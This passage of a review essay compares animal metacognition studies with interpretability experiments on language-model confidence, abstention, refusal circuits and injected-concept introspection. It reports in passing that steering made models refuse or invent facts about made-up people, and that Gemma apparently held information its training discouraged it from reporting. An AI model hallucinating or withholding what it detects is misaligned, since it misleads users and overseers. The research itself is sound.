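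Kumaran and colleagues ranked questions by a margin, Gemma's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. They built a steering direction from 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups didn't differ in accuracy, and the researchers balanced the answer options it had chosen across them. They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions where it could abstain. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them.

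| Steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

(The shares of right and wrong answers follow from the other two columns.)

This effect is very large given that the added vector was never more than 6% of the size of the activations. The two directions also had opposite effects, so steering probably did not merely disrupt the model.

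Steering mostly changed how readily Gemma answered. It answered about 60 more questions per 100 in the second row than in the first, and got about 51% of those additional questions right. That is only slightly below the 59% it got right on the questions it answered in both conditions, assuming those answers stayed the same. This looks like a change in an animal's willingness to gamble, which is also one possible reading of the pulvinar experiment.

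### What the direction encodes

The main worry about this experiment is how the researchers built the direction. In the high-margin group, Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 in its best answer and 0.12 in abstaining. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differed both in how sure Gemma was of its answer and in how close it was to choosing "5", the option to abstain.

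The direction may partly encode the abstention response itself. If so, steering would resemble stimulating the neurons that move a monkey's hand towards the opt-out button. The monkey would opt out more often, but the experimenter would have learned nothing about its confidence.

The researchers followed standard practice in wanting a direction from the same setting in which they would apply it, but the forced test is a cleaner source because its prompt contains no option to abstain. A direction built from confident and unsure answers there couldn't encode a tendency to choose "5". If it still changed how often the model abstained, the evidence that it represents confidence would be much stronger. Giving the option to abstain a different number on each question would also help, since a direction that only suppressed "5" would then stop working.

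### The mediation result

Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to divide steering's effect on abstention among the routes it might take. On the confidence route, steering shifts probability from abstaining to the best answer. On the policy route, steering makes the model more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence.

The effect through each route is the effect of steering on the intermediate quantity multiplied by that quantity's effect on abstention. One unit of steering raised the net shift in confidence by 0.11, and each unit of that shift changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. The confidence route therefore accounted for about −0.55, or 67%, of the total effect of −0.82, and the policy route accounted for 26%.

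Steering also had a direct effect of −0.32, another 39% of the total, so the three shares add up to about 132%. The researchers explain that the shares needn't add up to 100% in this kind of statistical model.

A bigger problem is that the measure of confidence includes the probability of choosing "5", and the outcome is whether the model chooses "5". A direction that did nothing except suppress "5" would produce much the same result. Suppose the best answer has a score of 1, the other three have 0, and "5" has 1.2. Lowering the score for "5" by 1 has these effects:

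| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best answer | 30% | 39% |
| Probability of abstaining | 37% | 18% |

Because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, confidence in the best answer rises by nine points even though its score hasn't changed. The mediation analysis would count this as a shift in confidence. The experiment shows that Gemma's activations contain a direction that controls abstention, but the 67% isn't good evidence that the direction represents confidence.

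### Changing confidence after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, avoided this problem by changing what the model said about an answer it had already given. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question and Gemma's earlier answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence in that answer.

Researchers wanted to know whether a language model works out its confidence only when asked or has already done so while processing the answer. A model reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break after the answer can't depend on the request for confidence that follows. If the model computes confidence only on request, there should be no confidence signal to steer at the line break.

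Steering at the line break raised and lowered Gemma's ratings, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. One token after the line break, it had no effect. The researchers conclude that Gemma evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when it needs a rating.

Swapping activations between questions also changed the model's confidence ratings. When a high-confidence question received the line-break activations from a low-confidence one, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, which served as a control for the disturbance that any foreign activations cause.

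This is better evidence for a confidence signal than the abstention experiment. The direction is very unlikely to encode a plan to give a particular rating, because at the line break the model has not yet reached the request for one. Response competition isn't an issue either, since the answer has already been written. The stored signal also predicted the ratings better than the answer's token probabilities did, so the ratings don't just reflect how easily the model produced the answer.

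Steering at the colon just before the answer had no effect on the ratings, although steering at a similar position strongly affected abstention. The two experiments may have changed different things, but the question format could also explain the result. The trivia questions had no options, so Gemma had no answer to evaluate at that colon, whereas in the abstention experiment it had already processed all four options.

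### Familiar names and refusal by default

Earlier research had found internal signals that affect whether a model declines to answer a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise.

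The researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active on known names of every type, such as "Michael Jordan", and another on unknown ones, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The second feature was also more active on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

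They then steered the chat version of the smallest model on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, while removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening this feature could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature led it to invent facts about a player who didn't exist. They also steered with random features for comparison, which matters because the steering was about twice as large as the model's activations.

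The "unknown" feature also disrupts the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a name, so this result doesn't cleanly separate confidence from knowledge. The model may refuse more often partly because it can retrieve less, much as the monkey opted out more often after a magnetic pulse disrupted its memory.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that a circuit for declining to answer is active by default and is suppressed by features for things the model knows about. In an example from IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When Anthropic's researchers added signals of familiarity, it invented an answer.

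The familiarity of a name overrides the model's default of declining to answer, whatever the strength of any particular answer. This distinguishes the mechanism from response competition, which it resembles. It gives the model a crude assessment of what it knows. A model may recognise a politician's name without knowing where she went to school, and VentureBeat explains that it can hallucinate in such cases.

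Familiarity may also be partly a public cue, so the useful test is again to ask the model about equally familiar people and check whether it declines the questions it would get wrong.

### Reporting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested more directly whether models can report on their own activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when he asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

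Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. To succeed, it had to report an injection before mentioning the injected word, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a steered model might otherwise infer the injection from text it had already written, such as repeated mentions of dust. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

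Injection might just make a model say yes more often. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. Smaller models can fail this control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection made Llama 3.1 8B lean towards "Yes" as much when asked whether humans can breathe underwater as when asked about the injection.

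Success also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection. He stresses that the models usually fail and that he has not directly shown that they represent their own states. All the models he tested predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better or worse.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B does this task. One set of features promotes the answer "No" by default, and features in earlier layers suppress this set when they detect a disturbance. Separate mechanisms, mostly in later layers, identify the concept. This resembles Claude's refusal circuit, in which other features can also switch off a default response.

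The same study found that removing a direction linked to refusals raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If half the trials had an injection, overall accuracy would rise from 55% to 78%, so the model was not just saying yes indiscriminately. Gemma seems to have had information that its training discouraged it from reporting. A low detection rate can therefore partly reflect reluctance, as with the person who rarely escaped from hard trials.

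Researchers disagree about whether detecting an injection shows introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections but suggest that the models may only be sensitive to irregularity, without representing their own states. They also discuss Lederman and Mahowald's argument that models notice an anomaly but can't reliably identify it, and often guess common words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can still be introspective if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into words.

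This dispute matters less for uncertainty monitoring than it might seem to. A mechanism that detects anomalies, such as a concept that an experimenter has injected, might not register that a language model doesn't know an answer, because not knowing is an ordinary state for the model.

### The missing dissociation

In the animal experiments, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex or disrupting area 46d made waiting times less predictive of whether the animal was right, without changing its accuracy. None of these model experiments is fully equivalent.

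| Intervention | What changed | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Gemma before it answers | How often it abstained | Not measured on a forced test |
| Steering Gemma after it answers | Its stated confidence | Already fixed in the prompt |
| Strengthening the "unknown" feature | How often it refused | Fact retrieval was also disrupted |

The second experiment comes closest because it changes confidence without changing accuracy, but the model had already answered, so its accuracy couldn't have changed. The rats and monkeys made their choices after the drug or the early pulse, which could have lowered their accuracy but didn't.

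Steering before the answer may also have little effect on accuracy. With the strongest steering towards high confidence, Gemma answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right, close to its 55.1% on the original forced test. But the questions weren't exactly the same, and steering could have corrected some answers and made others wrong.

A proper test of whether a model's answers and confidence come from separate signals would intervene before a forced answer and measure both accuracy and confidence. Raising or lowering confidence wouldn't be enough, because that could happen even if both came from a single signal. For example, halving the differences between the four options' scores would make the model less confident, but it would still pick the same options, and its confidence would still rank the questions in much the same order.

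Researchers should instead try to remove the differences in confidence between questions. They could build a confidence direction from forced tests and, on new questions, set each activation's component along that direction to its average value. If Gemma's answers stayed as accurate but its abstentions and ratings no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, the result would match the one from the rats. If its answers got worse too, that would suggest its confidence isn't separate from the process that chooses the answer.

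## Differences between species and between model sizes

Researchers have tested about a dozen primate species and a few other animals for metacognition. If some species could monitor their uncertainty and others could not, the pattern might show what the ability depends on. Comparing language models of different sizes might also help show this.

| Animals | Designs and numbers of animals | Results |
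|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Tubes (26 in one study), opting out, walking to the food (3 chimpanzees) | Passed, but individuals vary a lot |
| Rhesus macaques | Opting out (often 2 to 12 per study), betting, tubes (120, one trial each) | Passed several designs with good controls |
| Japanese macaques | Tubes (10) | Passed, with many needless looks |
| Tufted capuchins | Opting out (6 and 10), betting (17 began training), tubes (5), walking to the food | Mixed |
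| Three species of lemur | Tubes | No evidence so far |
| Rats | Opting out (3 of 8 did so in one study, and another tested 9), looking back (6), waiting (10) | Positive, but disputed |
| Pigeons | Opting out | Mostly negative, but disputed |

A table like this partly shows how much researchers have studied each species. In their review, Subias and colleagues give a species their top grade only if it has passed several designs with suitable controls. Bonobos get the middle grade because researchers have tested them only with tubes, and capuchins get the same grade because their results conflict.

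A pass can also have more than one explanation. Orangutans and gorillas have chosen one certain grape over searching for two under a cup when they lacked the information to find them. But in each experiment, only one animal did this when it had to decide before the memory test, so response competition could explain most of the results. The lemurs' failure is just as hard to interpret, because they may not have understood that they could see through the transparent tubes used as a control, and looking may have taken so little effort that they had no reason to be selective.

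*When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) lists capuchins, pigeons and Arctic foxes among the few species reported to fail opt-out tests, although a later study may contradict the pigeon result. Honeybees are among the species reported to pass. If honeybees pass a test that capuchins fail, either the ability doesn't follow general intelligence or the test doesn't measure the ability very well.

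### The capuchins' missing response

Capuchins are the most informative case because they failed a test that was almost identical to one they passed. In *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009) gave six capuchins two versions of the pixel-density task. One version had an opt-out response, and the other had a Middle response that earned food for displays of medium density.

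The capuchins readily used the Middle response but almost never opted out. In a second experiment, the researchers matched the overall pace and reward structure of the two tasks. Five of the six monkeys behaved as before, and the sixth opted out appropriately.

Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) argue in *The Curious Incident of the Capuchins* that this rules out the usual associative explanations. Both tasks used the same displays, and the monkeys gave the Middle and opt-out responses with the same joystick movement. The tendencies to answer Sparse and Dense should have weakened equally in the middle of the range, so response competition should have produced both responses or neither. The capuchins also lost thousands of seconds to timeouts by not opting out. In the final experiment, they could have gained more from opting out than from the Middle response.

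The argument counts against any model in which a weak urge to answer is enough to produce an opt-out, and against the explanation that the animal learns to earn as much food as possible per minute. But it doesn't rule out that the animal cares mainly about the next pellet. Suppose a capuchin can only guess whether a display is sparse or dense. Guessing brings food half the time, a correct Middle response always brings food, and opting out never does. A capuchin that hardly minded timeouts would use the Middle response and never opt out.

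Smith and colleagues object that even if a mathematical model could fit both tasks with very different settings, it wouldn't explain why the animals' settings changed. In this example, though, the settings stay the same and only the food changes.

### Making all the outcomes alike

In *Exploring Potential Mechanisms Underlying the Lack of Uncertainty Monitoring in Capuchin Monkeys*, Perdue, Church and colleagues (2015) tested this explanation by removing food from the density task. Ten capuchins judged density, and their responses determined only how long they waited for a second task, in which they could earn food by matching pictures. The second task came immediately after a right answer, 6 seconds after an opt-out and 30 seconds after a wrong answer.

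A monkey with probability p of being right waits an average of 30(1 − p) seconds if it answers. To minimize its average wait, it should opt out whenever p is below 80%. When it can only guess, it waits an average of 15 seconds if it answers, compared with 6 if it opts out.

The capuchins, including some that had never done the task before, learned to answer Sparse and Dense correctly, so they were sensitive to the waits. But none of them used the opt-out response appropriately, which is good evidence that the lack of food for opting out isn't the whole explanation.

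A taste for risk could still explain why capuchins guess instead of opting out. Many animals value a reward after D seconds roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + kD), where k measures their impatience. If k is 0.2, the matching task is worth 1 when it comes immediately after a correct guess, 0.45 when it comes 6 seconds after opting out, and 0.14 when it comes 30 seconds after a wrong guess. A guess with an even chance of being correct is then worth 0.57 on average, more than opting out, even though the average wait is longer. The time the matching task takes would reduce this advantage. Experimenters could measure the effect by offering capuchins a choice between a certain 6-second wait and an even chance of no wait or a 30-second wait, without requiring them to judge density.

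Experiments that changed the odds support this explanation. Perdue and colleagues report that capuchins opt out appropriately when a guess is very unlikely to succeed. When they had to find the largest of six shapes, where a blind guess is right only 17% of the time, most capuchins sometimes opted out, though less often than rhesus macaques did. Subias and colleagues describe a later experiment in which changing the rewards also made capuchins opt out more on trials they were likely to fail, though again at a fairly low rate.

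Attention and task load may matter too. Capuchins did better at finding hidden food when there were fewer cups to keep track of. They also did well in the one study that let them walk to a food dispenser before learning whether they had been right, although their movements were less precise than the chimpanzees'. But they looked needlessly into transparent tubes, and into bent tubes that could never show them the food. When looking took more effort, they looked less often both when it was useful and when it was needless.

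The capuchins seem to have some ability to tell when they are likely to fail, but they use it in fewer situations than macaques do. Subias and colleagues suggest that the capuchins' results also make it unlikely that macaques treat opting out as another category response. That doesn't follow, because two species can learn the same task in different ways. The macaques whose opt-outs suffered most from a memory load are better evidence that macaques don't treat opting out this way.

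### When monitoring pays

Animals might also differ because monitoring is more useful in some environments than in others. Watson explores this with a simulation in which each individual inherits two traits. Monitoring, M, determines how accurately an individual estimates its chance of success, and bias, B, makes it more or less willing to try regardless of that chance.

Each individual faces 100 decisions:

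1. The simulation draws a chance of success, P, from a distribution with a fixed mean and spread.
2. The individual's estimate of P varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 − M. It then adds B to this estimate.
3. It tries the task if the adjusted estimate, multiplied by the reward R, is above 1. Otherwise it opts out and receives 1.
4. If it tries, it receives R with probability P and nothing otherwise.

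After the last decision, the individual's fitness is its total payoff minus cM, where c sets how much monitoring reduces fitness. Fitter individuals leave more offspring, which inherit their traits with small random changes. Watson ran the simulation with values of c from 5 to 20.

The table shows why the results depend on the environment. It compares the expected payoffs of an individual that always makes the same choice with those of one that knows P exactly, over 100 decisions and before any deduction for monitoring.

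| Task | Mean of P | R | Best fixed choice | Perfect monitoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, difficulty varies a lot | 0.50 | 2 | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| Moderate, difficulty varies little | 0.50 | 2 | 100 | 109 | 9 |
| Hard but very rewarding, varies a lot | 0.25 | 4 | 100 | 141 | 41 |
| Easy and very rewarding, varies a lot | 0.75 | 4 | 300 | 302 | 2 |

(These values use Watson's distributions, with precision 2 for tasks that vary a lot and 20 for the one that varies little.)

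In the last row, trying every time is almost as good as knowing the true odds. In the third row, trying every time earns no more than never trying, but an individual that can spot the unusually easy cases does much better. Similarly, in Watson's simulations, monitoring evolved when difficulty varied a lot and success was uncertain, and most strongly when the task was hard but very rewarding. When difficulty varied little, a fixed bias was usually enough.

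When tasks were easy and rewarding, moderate monitoring sometimes evolved together with a bias towards trying. Selection on monitoring was weak because strong monitoring with a small bias earned about as much as no monitoring with a large bias. Watson suggests that capuchins may have evolved under such conditions, which would explain why they can monitor their uncertainty but usually gamble. Nobody has measured whether their natural foraging is easy and rewarding in this way.

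The model also can't show how an animal estimates P, its chance of success. The animal could use the strength of a memory, or learn that a certain kind of nut is hard to open. Watson notes that the results would probably be the same if animals estimated the size of the reward instead.

### Larger language models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, compared models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were in a suitable format.

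The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question correctly. The predictions were fairly good and partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but were less well calibrated there.

Liu and colleagues find that later studies also tend to link size with better metacognition. But these studies mostly compare models with fewer than 9 billion parameters with large commercial models of undisclosed size. The commercial models also differ in their training, so size may not be why they do better. Newer models aren't reliably better either. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, GPT-5 did poorly and only the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved its team's accuracy.

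### Reasoning and post-training

Training models to reason step by step has greatly improved their answers to hard questions, but it has not reliably improved their judgement of those answers. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Barkan and others in which leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but reasoning models predicted it no better than the others. They also describe a study by Sha and others in which longer reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment less accurate. In some families of reasoning models, the smallest model had the highest metacognitive sensitivity. That study used only digit-manipulation tasks, so the result may not hold for factual questions.

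*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, with 20 models and 20 datasets. The questions included ones with no known answer, missing information or false premises. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining when they should. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where such training is supposed to help. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more, but didn't solve the problem.

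These results matter to anyone who relies on a model to say when a question can't be answered. They are weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because any careful reader could find the flaw in many of the questions. As with clarifying questions, a model that declines a maths problem because a number is missing has noticed a gap in the problem, not in its own knowledge. A model could be good at finding such flaws but bad at judging which historical dates it remembers, or the reverse.

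Other kinds of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, have mixed effects. Liu and colleagues summarise a study by Cacioli in which the original and post-trained versions of Llama 3 models had almost the same d′ and meta-d′. The ratio of the two was slightly lower after post-training, mainly on science questions. In work by Liu and others, rewarding models for metacognitive accuracy during training made their stated confidence match their internal uncertainty more closely. The effect of post-training probably depends on what it rewards, as one would expect from the associative models of opting out.

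There is little evidence on more recent models, and the results depend heavily on the method. Dai's tests of verbal confidence, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, gave ratios of meta-d′ to d′ between about 0.62 and 0.92. Wang and others used answer probabilities from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and got ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. A change of method could easily hide or imitate an effect of size, and the tasks also differed, so these results don't show that small models know themselves better.

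### Better knowledge and better self-knowledge

A larger model usually knows more, and this alone can improve its scores, even if it and a small model both claim 90% confidence in every answer.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The large model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no better than the small one's at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. AUROC also tends to rise with skill at the task, whereas in theory the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ does not. Cacioli found that the two measures ranked the models in exactly opposite orders.

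Learning more can also lower a model's measured sensitivity. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 70 right with high confidence, 20 wrong with low confidence, and 10 wrong with high confidence because it believes something false. Its AUROC is 0.83. If it then learns the 20 answers it was unsure of and gives them with high confidence, its only remaining errors are the 10 false beliefs, and its AUROC falls to 0.50. The model is as able to monitor itself as before, but it no longer makes the mistakes it could detect. This may partly explain why more capable models don't always show higher sensitivity.

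### Separating ability from willingness

A trend that survives these corrections could still have more than one cause. A larger model might be better at reading its own internal state, or it might know more about which topics are obscure and predict its failures from the question, as an onlooker could. Running the test with invented birthplaces on models of several sizes with the same kind of training would help separate these possibilities, because knowing more about the world wouldn't give the larger models an advantage.

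Experimenters could compare macaques and capuchins in a similar way, by adjusting the task's difficulty until both species were equally accurate on forced tests and then adjusting the timeouts until both opted out equally often. If the capuchins still declined the wrong tests, the species would differ in more than risk tolerance. If they chose as well as the macaques, risk tolerance would be the likelier explanation for their earlier failures. In that case, both species might be monitoring their uncertainty, or both might be comparing learned values.

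## Whether acting on uncertainty is knowing what one believes

Suppose experimenters had ruled out public cues, response competition and learned values, and a monkey still declined the tests it would have failed. It would be acting on a private state of uncertainty, but it might have no thoughts about that state. It might decline a test without ever thinking "I'm not sure whether the display is dense," which, unlike "The display is dense," is a thought about oneself.

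Philosophers call thoughts about the world first-order, and thoughts about thoughts higher-order or metarepresentational. Peter Carruthers has argued since 2008 that first-order thoughts are enough to explain the animal experiments.

### An opt-out trial in first-order terms

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers accepts the case that the animals aren't just following learned associations, and credits them with flexible, controlled decisions.

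Carruthers's 2008 explanation relies on beliefs and desires that vary in strength. A monkey might half believe that a display is dense. If its plans to answer Dense and Sparse are almost equally strong, a gatekeeping mechanism stops it from acting on the slightly stronger one and prompts it to gather more information. This mechanism monitors and controls other mental processes, so it seems to meet the broad definition of metacognition. But Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that controlling a process isn't the same as representing it. Attention, for example, controls perception but isn't considered metacognition.

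Carruthers and Ritchie added feelings to the account in 2012. On their view, a hard trial in the pixel-density task might go like this:

1. The monkey sees a display of medium density and imagines answering Dense.
2. It expects that this will probably lead to a timeout, so the idea feels bad.
3. It imagines answering Sparse, which feels just as bad.
4. It imagines opting out, which it expects to bring up a new trial without a timeout. This feels better.
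5. It opts out.

All of these thoughts are about the display, an action or its consequences. The monkey's uncertainty causes it to opt out without the monkey having to think "I am uncertain".

Imagining the options takes working memory, so Carruthers says the account also explains why a memory load disrupted opting out in macaques. The account would still have to explain why the load disrupted the Middle response less. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that capuchins rarely opt out because they are less sensitive to risk, which fits the later finding that capuchins opt out more when a guess is very unlikely to succeed.

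Carruthers and Williams explain Hampton's memory test in a similar way. A monkey that still has an image of the picture in mind expects to do well, so it takes the test. To a monkey without an image, declining looks like the better choice. They conclude that success "requires the monkey to have a memory, not to monitor its memory". Likewise, a chimpanzee could walk to the food dispenser because it thinks "that picture was on the screen before", without thinking about its own confidence.

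Carruthers and Williams attribute information seeking to curiosity about the world, and point out that infants are curious too. A ten-month-old who has seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall will try banging the object on a surface. They describe this as a question about whether the object is solid, not about what the infant knows.

### Why people opt out

Smith's group supports the stronger interpretation by analogy with people, who say they opt out because they are unsure. In *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals* (2005), Smith and Washburn describe some of the closest known similarities between human and animal performance.

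Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, goes further and holds that metacognition is conscious by definition, because nobody could think about their own thoughts without being conscious of them. Under this definition, researchers would have to show that a monkey is conscious of its thoughts before calling it metacognitive, so the experiments would be no more informative than before.

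Carruthers and Williams reply that people's explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence. Someone who is asked why she opted out can infer that she must have been unsure, even if she had no such thought at the time. And if she did have the thought, it may not have made her opt out.

Carruthers had proposed testing this with people who have difficulty thinking about mental states, as many autistic people do. They should opt out as well as anyone else but be worse at judging their own uncertainty. Carruthers, Williams and three colleagues later gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task modelled on the animal experiments, and asked them to rate their confidence in a task with similar materials. The autistic adults did as well on the opt-out task but worse on the confidence ratings. Skill at understanding other people's minds was related to performance on the ratings but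 not on the opt-out task.

In both groups, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. This is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it seems, because measurement noise lowers the correlation between scores. If the abilities had a true correlation of 0.5, but only 30% of the variation in each task's scores reflected real differences between people, the expected correlation between the scores would be 0.15. Noise doesn't easily explain why autism affected only one of the tasks, but the reason could be that rating confidence requires putting it into words or numbers, while opting out doesn't.

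Carruthers and Williams admit that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, only one of which involves understanding minds. They see little reason to believe this, but their main philosophical opponent holds a similar view.

### Feelings about one's own thinking

The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which uses concepts such as knowledge and belief, from procedural metacognition, which works through feelings. Someone trying to remember a name may feel that she knows it before she can recall it. On Proust's account, unconscious processes detect signs of how the search is going, such as how quickly possible answers come to mind and how many there are. Because these signs have accompanied success or failure in the past, they produce a feeling of knowing or doubt, which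 she can use to decide whether to keep trying.

Carruthers and Proust both think that animals have feelings of uncertainty, that these feelings guide decisions, and that an animal doesn't need a concept of mind to have them. They disagree about what the feelings track. Carruthers and Ritchie suggest that an uncertain animal feels bad because it will probably miss a reward, whereas Proust thinks the feeling tracks how well the animal's perception or memory is working.

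Proust cites an experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues in which monkeys earned a token for each correct judgement of pixel density, lost all their tokens after a mistake, and could cash in their tokens before answering. Englund and Beran, in *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take*, report that the monkeys cashed in more often when they had more tokens. Proust takes this to show that the monkeys combined their uncertainty with the expected reward.

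But simple risk appraisal predicts the same result. A monkey with a 50% chance of being right would lose, on average, one token if it has two and three tokens if it has six. So it should be more willing to cash in when it has six, whether its bad feeling is about making a mistake or about losing tokens.

Proust also cites an experiment in which Goupil and Kouider hid a toy in one of two boxes and, after a delay, let infants aged 12 and 18 months point to a box. The toy was in a hidden pocket that the infants couldn't reach, so the researchers could measure how long they kept searching. The search time depended on both the delay and whether the infants had pointed to the right box. Proust argues that if the infants were only responding to the strength of their memory, the delay alone should have mattered. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay, for instance because an infant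 was distracted on one trial. A stronger memory could lead to both a right choice and a longer search.

In another study, three-and-a-half-year-olds rated their confidence by choosing from a row of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for answers they remembered than for ones they had forgotten, yet they looked longer at the confident faces when they were right. Like the autistic adults, the children showed their confidence better in their behaviour than in their reports. Proust sees procedural metacognition in results like this, while Carruthers and Williams would say the behaviour isn't metacognitive. More experiments of this kind won't settle the question, because both sides expect the same result.

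Carruthers objects that Proust's definition makes metacognition trivial, since the brain also monitors and corrects movements and perception. Proust replies that procedural metacognition applies only to activities such as remembering and learning, and that it works through conscious feelings, which an agent can follow or ignore. This narrows the definition, but nobody has directly measured whether a monkey's feelings are conscious. Proust infers that they are, partly from similarities between brains and partly from the need to weigh confidence against rewards on a common scale. A simple computer program can do that weighing, so the need for a common scale isn't strong evidence of consciousness.

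### Being unsure and knowing it

An animal can drink because it is thirsty without knowing that it is thirsty. Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it also applies to uncertainty. An animal can opt out, bet low or look again because it is unsure or because it knows that it is unsure. According to Subias and colleagues, Perner considers this the biggest difficulty in detecting metacognition from behaviour.

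Subias and colleagues respond that the metacognitive illusions and the brain experiments suggest remembering something and being confident about it are two different states. A monkey could be in both without knowing that it was in either.

Carruthers thinks that people know their own minds by using the same abilities they use to understand other people's. If so, what apes understand about others may limit what they can know about themselves. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment in which low-ranking chimpanzees preferred to go for food that a dominant chimpanzee hadn't seen being hidden. Apes therefore seem to understand something about what others have seen and know. But they have consistently failed tests that require them to act on someone else's false belief, and studies that test whether they understand false beliefs by measuring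 where they look are controversial.

An ape might therefore be able to represent that it hasn't seen where the food is, but not that it has a belief about the food that could be false. The tubes task can't distinguish between these abilities, because not knowing where the food is gives an ape enough reason to look.

### One signal or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, also distinguish first-order from second-order models, but they use the terms to describe how the brain computes confidence. In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same signal as the decision. In a second-order model, a partly separate process evaluates the decision, much as one might judge someone else's performance.

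Suppose a subject has to say whether some dots are moving left or right. Its decision signal averages 1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. If the subject answers "right" whenever the signal is above zero and "left" otherwise, it will be correct 84% of the time.

In the first-order model, its confidence can never be below 50%, because it would have given the other answer. In a second-order model, another signal helps to evaluate the answer. Suppose this signal is as accurate as the first but has independent noise, and let y be its value, counted as positive if it supports the answer given. The odds that the answer is right are then

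5.3 × e^(2y).

The 5.3 comes from the subject's overall accuracy (0.84/0.16, before rounding).

| Second signal (y) | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 0 | 84% |
| −1 | 42% |
| −2 | 9% |

This subject would judge 57% of its mistakes, but only 3% of its right answers, more likely wrong than right. If the two signals shared all their noise, the second would add no information, and the models would make the same predictions.

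People often notice their mistakes without being told. This seems to favour the second-order model, but a single system could also revise its answer, because the brain may keep processing the evidence after a person responds. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) suggests that both confidence and noticing errors depend on this continued processing.

A better way to distinguish the models is to test whether the response itself affects confidence. In the second-order model, the response is a clue to the decision signal, so information about the response should affect confidence even when the evidence stays the same. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports that information about actions does contribute to people's judgements of their decisions. The same researchers had previously found that some features of a stimulus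 accounted for variation in people's decisions, and different features for variation in their judgements of those decisions. The effects of disabling parts of animals' brains also fit a second-order model, although they could result from cutting off a copy of a single signal.

A second-order computation doesn't have to produce a higher-order thought. The subject could conclude "that answer was probably right", which is a thought about the answer rather than about a mental state. But the computation needs some estimate of the subject's own reliability, such as the 84% in the example. In a review of research on confidence, Fleming argues that people's confidence in their decisions depends on a possibly inaccurate model of their own cognitive system. Using such a model is closer to self-knowledge than reading confidence from a single signal, but a system could learn a number for its reliability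 without having any concept of belief.

### What this means for language models

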